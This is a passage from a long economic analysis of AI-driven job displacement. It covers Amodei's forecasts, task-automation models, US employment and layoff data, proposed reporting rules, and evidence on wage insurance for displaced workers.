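Amodei used two ideas to explain why the remaining 10% might expand. The first is the Jevons paradox, which he also cites in the June essay. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. In the formula, this happens when the elasticity is above 1.

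The paradox holds only while engines still need some coal. Engines that needed none would have ended the demand for coal, however much power people wanted. The same applies to labor, so cheaper legal services can create work for lawyers only if a lawyer still has to do part of each case.

Even then, new demand takes time to appear, and it may not help the people who lost their work. Lichtenberg points out that a larger market for legal services is good for partners at big law firms but does little for first-year associates whose document review has disappeared. He also cites bank tellers, whose jobs survived the arrival of cash machines but declined sharply over the following two decades. Dimon, defending the optimistic view on stage, said capitalism was very good at recreating jobs but acknowledged that life did not always improve for a town that lost its factory.

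The second idea is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. If AI does a share *a* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the job ten times faster, the whole job is only 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would be no more than ten times faster, because the human part would take as long as before. Once AI does everything, only the AI's speed limits how fast the job gets done.

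Amdahl's law is one reason the very fast growth and lasting job loss in Amodei's warning could arrive together. While people still do 10% of the work, they have jobs, but they also limit how much the economy can produce. Automating that last 10% removes both the jobs and the limit.

Human attention has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so twice as much output would fill the whole week.

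Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents and by monitoring what the agents do. The formula doesn't include this new human work. The work may not last, because reading the output is a bottleneck only if someone requires people to read all of it. A company could decide to check a sample or have another AI do the checking. The human share of the job would then shrink even if the AI got no better at the original work.

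### When the remaining tasks matter more

In the arithmetic so far, a job is a list of separate tasks, and automating one doesn't change the others. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a different model of production, named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the O-ring model, a product depends on several essential steps, and doing one badly reduces the value of all the others.

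In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans explains how he and Avi Goldfarb apply this model to automation. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among essential tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

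Suppose the value of a legal case is the quality of the document review multiplied by the quality of the strategy, and each hour a lawyer spends on a task adds one point of quality. With 20 hours on each task, the case is worth 20 × 20, or 400. If AI does the review as well as the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend all 40 hours on strategy, and the case is worth 20 × 40, or 800. Automation has improved the service, and the lawyer still works 40 hours. Clients may also pay more for a better service or buy more of it.

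Better AI makes this lawyer more valuable at first. If it did the review twice as well, the case would be worth 1,600 instead of 800. But this lasts only as long as AI can't do the strategy. Without a lawyer, the original case would be worth nothing, so the lawyer adds the full 800. Now suppose AI learns to do strategy at a quality of 30, still worse than the lawyer's 40. The firm can get 20 × 30, or 600, without the lawyer, who now adds only 200. If the lawyer costs more than that, the firm will do without one.

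The lawyer's bargaining position can therefore collapse before AI is as good as a person at everything. Gans argues, though, that the effect on wages is harder to predict when full automation becomes credible, because the worker may be contributing more even as the firm's alternative to employing them improves.

### Whether AI removes the expert tasks

Employment in an occupation can grow while the job gets worse. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as eliminate jobs. Their framework covers outcomes from gradual automation to human labor becoming completely obsolete. According to Gans, they call a task expert if it involves solving problems or making decisions and requires special knowledge and training. They then ask whether automation removes the expert tasks or the easier ones.

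If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with unusual cases, problem-solving and talking to clients. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, such as a difficult diagnosis, many more people could do what remains, so employment may rise while pay falls.

This matters for the table, which holds wages constant. With an elasticity of 1.5, automating 90% of the work would triple employment. But if that 90% was what made the job hard to learn, many of the added jobs could go to newcomers, who would compete with people who had spent years training. A government that counted only jobs would then miss the harm to the original workers.

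Anthropic's software engineers do not fit neatly into either case. Writing code takes a lot of training, so AI has taken over an expert task. But the remaining work also seems demanding. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation. An engineer with the kind of expertise that has lost value may not have the kind that has become more valuable.

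Junior technical jobs have also become a smaller share of the jobs Anthropic is hiring for. This fits the idea that the remaining work needs experience, but it is limited evidence. The company is growing quickly, so it could be hiring more junior staff even as their share falls. It also uses AI far more than most employers do.

### Will AI reach 100%?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, think automating the last part of a job is much harder than Amodei thinks it is. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI shrinks the execution part, but they argue that better AI alone will not be enough to automate the other two. They chose software because AI is most advanced there and few regulations slow its adoption. If AI has not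 caused mass layoffs in software, they expect most other professions to be even safer.

Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly because AI companies find and fix their models' weaknesses quickly. That is a good argument about tasks that AI does badly, but a weaker one about tasks that people keep for other reasons. For example, a client may want a person to take responsibility for a decision, even if an AI would have made the same one. Amodei's example partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the forward deployed engineers he needs more of spend much of their time on deciding and delivering. It also partly supports his own view, because some engineers no longer add anything to the AI's work.

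According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that no occupation in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. By that measure, every occupation was still in the first phase of Amodei's argument, though we can't infer from this how long the phase will last. If Amodei is right, employment could look healthy for much of that phase, so the absence of job losses now is only weak evidence against him.

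### A better job, a smaller one or none

The last 10% is most likely to become a better job when its tasks determine the quality of the whole service, doing them well takes scarce expertise, and workers can use the time automation saves to do them better. Gans thinks judgment could remain this kind of bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services. Demand for the service must also grow enough to keep people employed, unless they spend all the saved time improving the service.

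The occupation shrinks if buyers want only a little more of the service when its price falls, or if the price barely falls. Gans expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work, though he says much depends on whether AI removes the expert tasks. The people who remain may still do well, as the accounting clerk does, so pay in an occupation can rise even as jobs are lost.

A job can also disappear while people still do 10% of its tasks, because employers decide how to combine the remaining tasks. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors, while a technical specialist checks the quality of the work. If AI reads the images, a hospital could have one person advise doctors and oversee the AI, or keep two specialists. A radiologist whose main strength was reading images might not suit either arrangement.

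Junior staff are especially exposed to this kind of reorganization. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work of ten first-year associates, leaving each with four hours a week. A law firm could keep one of them to do all 40 hours, or divide the work among lawyers with more experience and stop hiring first-year associates. In the second case, the entry-level position would disappear even though AI could not do the whole job.

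Amodei's best-known forecast, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, does not require AI to automate any job completely. If demand stayed the same, automating half of the work would be enough. Full automation matters more for his claim that the losses will last. If people still have to do part of most jobs, displaced workers can move to other jobs, although they may need new skills and may earn less.

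## Measuring job displacement, and what the data show so far

If AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs, governments will need to notice early enough to respond. Amodei puts collecting data first among his economic proposals because he thinks governments are unlikely to make good policy without it, though he concedes that it is easy to dismiss as inadequate to the problem.

### What the government would collect

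In its Framework, Anthropic asks for more money for the statistical agencies, lasting funding for surveys about AI, and reporting requirements for AI companies and the firms that use their products. It wants these efforts to focus on directly observable measures, such as how many workers use AI, how heavily they use it, and how productivity differs between firms that have adopted it and those that haven't. The small government unit it proposes would also test in advance whether the institutions that would have to absorb a shock could do so.

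Anthropic does not say which firms would have to report, how often, or what counts as an effect on the workforce. The last is difficult because a firm that stops hiring graduates after it buys an AI system may not know whether it would have hired them otherwise.

More money could fix some gaps in existing statistics. Most states' wage records list a worker's employer and pay but not their occupation, so officials can't use them to tell whether a bank is losing clerks or managers. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate does record occupation, but its sample is too small to track a group as narrow as 23-year-old programmers. The Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25% of US establishments now use it. But the bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so that figure isn't directly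 comparable with earlier ones.

### What Claude usage data can show

For the Economic Index, Claude sorts samples of its own conversations by the task involved, using the Labor Department's list of tasks for each occupation. It also identifies whether the user handed over the work or did it with Claude's help. The index shows which kinds of work people bring to Claude and how that changes from one release to the next.

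The index doesn't show whether those people then take on other work or lose their jobs. It also covers only one company's customers, and the March 2025 release left out the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. This was a large omission, since API use brings in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Later releases include the API.

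To make usage data more informative, Anthropic's economists combine them with estimates of which tasks AI could speed up, in a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if AI could in theory make it much faster and people already use Claude for it at work, and it gives assisted use half the weight of automated use. In early 2026, Claude covered 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although AI could in theory speed up 94% of them. An occupation can therefore have high theoretical exposure long before AI does much of its work.

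### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper that three Stanford economists first released in August 2025 and updated in 2026. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measure how employment has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

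Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15% by the same measure. Older workers show no comparable gap. The headline figure in the 2025 version was 13%, but it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with 19% would exaggerate the increase.

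The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs are not leaving or losing them more often than before. Base pay has hardly diverged.

The 19% gap can include young people who found work in other occupations, so it is not the share who are out of work. Someone who becomes an apprentice electrician instead of a junior programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group, both of which widen the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

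### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. For each standard deviation of extra automation (a typical difference between occupations), employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. This gap shrank steadily with age. In occupations where working with Claude was more common, employment of young workers showed no clear difference, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

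The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 doesn't explain the result well, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes it. Leaving out computer jobs also makes little difference, so the result is not simply an after-effect of the pandemic boom in technology hiring.

Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the economists adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 points. In firms they can follow only since 2021, it shrinks from 19 to 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. There are two possible reasons for this, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect, because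 AI is particularly good at the codified knowledge that formal education teaches.

Exposed occupations also began declining relative to other occupations in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30-point relative fall since the peak, 13 points reversed their pandemic boom. AI could plausibly explain only the other 17 points, which came after November 2022.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 13.2 points in the ADP sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the update, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. It presents the findings as early indicators and doesn't claim that AI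 caused the gap.

By contrast, a study of individual firms by the expense-management company Ramp and the data provider Revelio Labs found that heavy adopters of AI expanded their total and early-career staff by 10–12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly, according to the Windfall Trust. But those firms may be taking business from competitors, which then hire less, or they may have adopted AI because they were already growing. Together, these studies make it fairly likely that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but it is very uncertain how much of that difficulty is due to AI.

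### No rise in unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic's economists looked for a rise in unemployment rather than a fall in employment. Using the government's household survey, they compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, but it could have missed a smaller increase.

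In July 2026, McCrory reported that newer data still showed no relative deterioration. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (2026) reports that McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He also found that workers were not changing occupations faster than before, according to a summary of his essay in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

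Researchers outside Anthropic have reached similar conclusions. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. According to Brookings, the Budget Lab at Yale found that highly exposed workers were not a growing share of the unemployed.

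These results conflict less with the Stanford payroll study than they seem to. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who never gets a first job has no such occupation, so a comparison of exposed and unexposed workers leaves out the people who appear worst affected in the payroll data. Anthropic's economists found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% compared with 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no drop for older workers.

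### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Lichtenberg reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month and, in total, roughly 0.1% of the labor force. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll data suggest that most of the change has been in hiring, so the count probably misses the main effect. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

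The count could also be too high. A company may tell investors that it is adopting AI because it would rather not say that its sales are weak. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate count, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI even where AI was not replacing the jobs.

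Challenger's monthly figures swing widely, reflecting what companies announce more than how fast AI is improving. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. The number rose sharply again in November, as consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that this brought the total for 2026 to 142,393, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025.

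Goldman also sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, its economists described the effects as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. People who lose a job to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. So AI may harm younger workers by keeping firms from hiring them, and experienced workers through layoffs that are rare but slow to recover from.

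AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit people laid off from fields like graphic design.

### How far this contradicts Amodei

The evidence rules out only the fastest version of Amodei's May 2025 forecast, which could still come true by May 2030. If McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, unemployment would then have to climb from about 4% to 10% in less than three years. US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% during the recession that began in 2007, so such a rise has a precedent, but it would be a severe change from current conditions.

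Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs has a little more support. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen by 11% in three and a half years, though he forecast a loss of half.

McCrory and Amodei differ more about the next year or two than about the long run. On the *Odd Lots* podcast in June, McCrory said that AI had so far mostly made skilled workers more productive. He said it was not yet a general substitute for cognitive work, "although perhaps that's the trajectory we're on", according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He also said that better models may take time to affect the economy, because people have to start using them and because a model can't automate a complicated task at a company until it has the necessary information about it.

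A growing economy may be hiding some of AI's effect on jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Joseph Briggs of Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, we can infer little from the calm labor market of 2026 about what would happen in a recession. But Goldman's forecast is far milder than Amodei's. Goldman expects AI to displace about 9% of workers temporarily over ten years, and if most of them find new jobs within months, unemployment might never approach 10%.

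### The November 2026 jobs report

PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that the Labor Department lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists called the report confusing. The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and the two can easily move in different directions in a single month.

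According to the official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% between November 2025 and November 2026. Over the same period, the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. These figures imply that the share of adults with a job also fell slightly, from about 59.7% to 59.3%, so unemployment fell only because fewer people were looking for work. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and the extra people had all been looking for work without finding it, unemployment would have been about 5.1%.

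AI is not the obvious cause of the fall in the share of people with jobs. An aging population lowers participation as people retire, and McCrory noted that in June, employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. But the figures show that unemployment can fall over a year in which the share of people with jobs also falls, so anyone relying on the unemployment rate to detect job displacement could miss it.

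### Unemployment as a trigger for policy

Suppose 170 million people are in the labor force and 8.5 million of them are unemployed, a rate of 5%. AI then displaces 6 million workers. The new rate depends on how many of them keep looking for a job:

| Displaced workers who stop looking | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 million | 170 million | 8.5% |
| Half | 11.5 million | 167 million | 6.9% |
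| All | 8.5 million | 164 million | 5.2% |

The same 6 million people have lost their jobs in every row, but the unemployment rate could determine whether they get help. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once the rate reaches 8.5%. In this example, the bill would help if everyone kept looking for work, but not if half of them gave up.

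The Framework's 10% threshold for Tier 2 is further away. To reach it, AI would have to displace 8.5 million people if all of them kept looking for work, or about 15.5 million if half gave up. People generally have to look for work to receive unemployment benefits, so if their benefits run out before the threshold is reached, some may stop looking. That would lower the unemployment rate and delay the extension further.

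The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that follows the economics of AI, argues that hiring and labor force participation might be better measures than the unemployment rate. If firms mainly stop hiring, many of those affected will leave the labor force, never enter it, or work less than they want to. The unemployment rate would then rise late and understate the damage.

Anthropic partly anticipates this objection by telling governments to watch other signals, including participation and wages. But it sets no thresholds for them and does not say what a government should do if unemployment looks normal while these signals worsen. That could happen in the extreme scenario if pay adjusts quickly, because knowledge workers' wages would fall steeply while unemployment stayed low. Anthropic's list also omits hiring, where the signs of trouble are clearest so far.

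The alternatives have weaknesses too. Hiring has slowed since 2022 for workers of every age and level of exposure to AI, so a trigger based on hiring might have gone off even without AI. Labor force participation falls when people retire or go back to school. The unemployment rate is hard to dispute, which is useful in a trigger that automatically releases billions of dollars. A sensible compromise would be to keep it as the trigger for automatic payments and require the proposed government unit to investigate when the other measures cross set thresholds. For hiring, the unit could start with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll findings every month. The dashboard depends on ADP's cooperation, so a government that relied on it would need its own data in case ADP withdrew.

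### Reporting rules in Congress and the states

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, because of AI. Goldman's count omits the unfilled jobs. In July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was still pressing for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). No such federal requirement appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

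States have moved faster, and Giella reports that three of them require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further by making private employers report how AI affects their workforce and business practices, whether or not they lay anyone off. In late August, supporters were calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, which they described as the first law of its kind in the country, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The bill is close to what Anthropic wants from firms that adopt AI, but it would cover only one state and would not require AI companies to report how their customers use their models.

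## Wage insurance for workers who take lower-paid jobs

People who lose a long-held job often earn much less in their next one, so they may turn down offers and wait for something better. Wage insurance, one of the Framework's Tier 1 measures, temporarily pays them part of the difference between their old and new wages once they are back at work.

### How it could shorten unemployment

Suppose an analyst loses a job that paid $70,000 and is offered one that pays $45,000. If the lowest pay the analyst would accept, which economists call the reservation wage, is $50,000, the analyst turns the offer down and keeps looking. But if the government pays half of the $25,000 difference between the old and new salaries, the new job brings in $57,500, and the analyst takes it. The analyst also has a reason to search harder, because each possible offer is now worth more.

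In general, if the old job paid *w*₀, the new one pays *w*, and the government covers a share *φ* of the gap, the worker's income is:

*w* + *φ*(*w*₀ − *w*)

Wage insurance could leave people in worse jobs by making them less choosy. But job offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work. If the analyst waits nine months for $50,000, employers may by then be offering only $42,000. Whether wage insurance ultimately lowers people's pay depends on which effect is larger.

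### Paying the whole gap or part of it

In a footnote, Amodei describes wage insurance as paying people the difference between their new and old salaries. He doesn't specify a cap or time limit. Under this description, an analyst who went from a $70,000 job to a $45,000 job would get $25,000 a year, bringing their income back to $70,000.

At that rate, *φ* is 1 and the worker's income is always *w*₀. The analyst would have $70,000 whether the new job paid $30,000 or $69,000, with no financial reason to choose the better-paid job, ask for a raise or work longer hours. A raise from $45,000 to $60,000 would reduce the insurance payment by the full $15,000. If the government covered half of the gap instead, the same raise would increase the analyst's income from $57,500 to $65,000. Covering the whole gap does, however, give people the strongest incentive to take a job quickly.

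Amodei may have meant his one-sentence footnote as shorthand. In the Framework, Anthropic proposes a narrower version, a government-funded supplement that is "time-limited, capped", but does not say how much of the lost wages it would cover, what the cap would be or how long payments would last.

### The US program that ended in 2022

The United States has already tried a capped version of wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. The program mainly offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. In 2002 the government added a wage insurance pilot for older workers, and in 2009 it replaced the pilot with a permanent version that was easier to use.

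According to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), the program covered up to half of the gap between a worker's old and new pay, for up to two years and up to $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, which could pay no more than $50,000. From 2009 to 2011, the limits were $12,000 in total benefits and $55,000 in pay.

If the analyst had met the other conditions, they would have received half of the gap, or $12,500 a year, and reached the $10,000 limit in less than ten months. Under Amodei's footnote, the analyst would receive $50,000 over two years.

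The income ceiling could also reward people for taking lower pay. Someone who went from a $70,000 job to a $49,000 one would have received $108,000 over two years, including the $10,000 in wage insurance, compared with $102,000 and no insurance payment in a $51,000 job.

Typical white-collar workers who lose their jobs to AI would not have qualified for the program. It covered service companies, but the Labor Department had to certify that trade had caused the layoffs, and replacing staff with software did not count. Many professionals would also have earned too much. A manager whose salary fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing, despite losing more than the analyst.

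The age rule excluded the entry-level workers in Amodei's best-known forecast. Lowering the age would help only some of them, because a graduate who has never had a job has no previous wage to insure. Wage insurance also doesn't address the drop in hiring of young people shown in the Stanford payroll data.

No replacement appears to have become law by early December 2026, but the idea has support. In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) call for federal wage insurance for mid- and later-career workers. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), workers backed wage insurance and wanted help through the transition more than "a check to sit it out".

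### Comparing workers on either side of age 50

Workers laid off just after turning 50 could get wage insurance immediately, unlike slightly younger colleagues. The two groups should otherwise have similar prospects, so if the older group does noticeably better, wage insurance is a likely reason. Hyman and colleagues used this cutoff to study 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms, combining the trade program's records with Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings.

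The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which complicates the comparison because it leads some people to stop working. To separate the two effects, the economists looked at workers whose firms had applied to the trade program and been turned down. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

Two years after the layoffs, employment in the approved group was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age cutoff than just below it. In the rejected group, it was 7.7 points lower. The difference implies that wage insurance raised employment by about 16.5 points. Nearly half of that estimate depends on the rejected workers being a fair comparison. The economists tested this at age 55, when the disability rules change again but the wage insurance rules do not, and found similar effects in the two groups. Without the correction for the rejected group,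 the estimate is 8.8 points, which is still large.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero by the end of the fourth. Over the four years, eligible workers spent about four months less out of work and earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. The gain was about a quarter of the $68,630 that workers just too young to qualify earned on average.

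Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that eligible workers accepted lower pay. They also found no difference in how often people changed industry, moved to another area or got jobs with faster-growing pay. These findings count against Amodei's claim that the payments would encourage people to start on "a new career ladder", though the study does support wage insurance as a way to get people back to work sooner. Younger workers might respond differently, since a 50-year-old has less time to benefit from a new career.

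The workers in the study also differ from those Amodei worries about most. Those in the approved group had earned about $45,000 before losing their jobs, and only 17% had a college degree. The effects did not vary by education, which is some reason to expect similar results among graduates. But *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance might do no more for long-run employment and earnings than the trade program's training.

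### Whether it pays for itself

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the program saved the government money. Eligible workers collected less in unemployment benefits and paid more tax, and the combined gain to the government exceeded the cost of the insurance payments. They left out any savings on disability benefits, which would have made the result more favorable.

This depends heavily on the design, as a rough calculation for the analyst shows. Suppose wage insurance gets the analyst into the $45,000 job three months sooner. If the government would otherwise have paid $450 a week in unemployment benefits, it saves $5,850. If it also collects 20% of the extra wages in tax, it gains another $2,250, for a total of $8,100. The trade program's $10,000 payment would have cost slightly more than that, while two years of payments under Amodei's footnote would cost $50,000, about six times the $8,100.

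The trade program could still bring the government more money than it spent because most people cost it less than the analyst would. Recipients got about $5,600 on average, and 85% never reached the cap. The insurance may also have led some eligible workers to search harder and find jobs that paid too much to qualify, so the government gained tax revenue without paying them anything. A program for better-paid workers would have larger wage losses to cover, and one that covered the whole loss would be much less likely to pay for itself.

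The savings may also be smaller outside the trade program, whose participants could receive unemployment benefits for up to three years if they were in training. In most states, other unemployed workers get 26 weeks of benefits. If wage insurance shortens a person's job search from twelve months to nine, it doesn't reduce spending on unemployment benefits, because they ran out after six months.

### Why Canada and Germany saw less

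Anthropic acknowledges in the Framework that evidence from Canada and Germany is "less encouraging". Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen workers in five cities 75% of their lost earnings for two years, a higher rate than in the US, but had only modest effects. For workers aged 50 and over, Germany offered to cover half of the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second. Early evaluations found minimal effects, and a later one's estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

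Hyman and colleagues think the rules kept people out of wage insurance programs. Canadians had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. In the US program, over 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germans had to apply before starting the new job, and job centers showed little interest in programs for older workers. Researchers in Germany told more people about the program, but few of those people used it.

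The US pilot supports this explanation. Before 2009, it had the same 26-week deadline as Canada's program, and few people used it. Use may also have been low because many people had not heard of the program and those who chose it had to give up training and longer unemployment benefits. A second Canadian program, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave people up to a year to find full-time work and paid half of the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. It raised employment and earnings about as much as the US program did and also paid for itself.

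The Canadian and German results are therefore better evidence about the effects of deadlines and paperwork than about wage insurance itself. But the Canadian trial also showed that a subsidy offer does not help people who can't find a suitable job in time, and AI could put more people in that position.

### Would it subsidize low wages?

If employers know that the government will top up a worker's pay, they can offer less. The US study could not test this properly because fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know who they were. In a national program, employers could assume that most recently laid-off applicants were insured. Covering only half of the gap would limit how much employers could cut pay, since the worker would still bear half of any cut.

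A fixed bonus for finding work would be the same for every job, so it wouldn't reward taking lower pay. Past trials of such bonuses had much smaller effects on employment than wage insurance, but the bonuses were only about a tenth as large as the average wage insurance payment. The trials therefore don't show how a $5,000 bonus would work.

Solon, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, object to transition programs in general. They argue that earlier programs did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else, and they include income supplements in this criticism. The US results are good evidence that the criticism doesn't apply to wage insurance, at least on a small scale.

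### Limiting it to AI, or covering everyone

The trade program shows how hard it is to tie help to one cause of job loss. Its investigators could subpoena company records but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61% of petitions over the program's history, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator a firm got. The effects of AI would be harder to isolate. A call center might close because its clients bought an AI system, moved the work abroad or went out of business, and its managers might not know which.

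Choosing occupations in advance would not solve the problem. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that about a decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so wage subsidies for radiologists would have gone to the wrong people.

The simplest answer is to insure displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The economist Robert Litan has proposed versions of wage insurance since the 1980s. His October 2026 paper, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, presents a plan with cost estimates for insuring workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

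His 2005 plan with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren gives an idea of what broad coverage costs. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* proposed covering half of workers' lost wages, up to $10,000 a year for two years, if they had permanently lost full-time jobs. They estimated that this would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, or about $6 billion in today's prices. The estimate was based on the ordinary job losses of the time, not a wave of displacement by AI.

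To see what such a wave might cost, suppose AI displaces 6 million people and half of them take jobs that pay $25,000 less, as the analyst did:

| Design | Paid to each worker over two years | Average yearly cost for 3 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gap, as in Amodei's footnote | $50,000 | $75 billion |
| Half of the gap, up to $10,000 a year, as in the 2005 plan | $20,000 | $30 billion |
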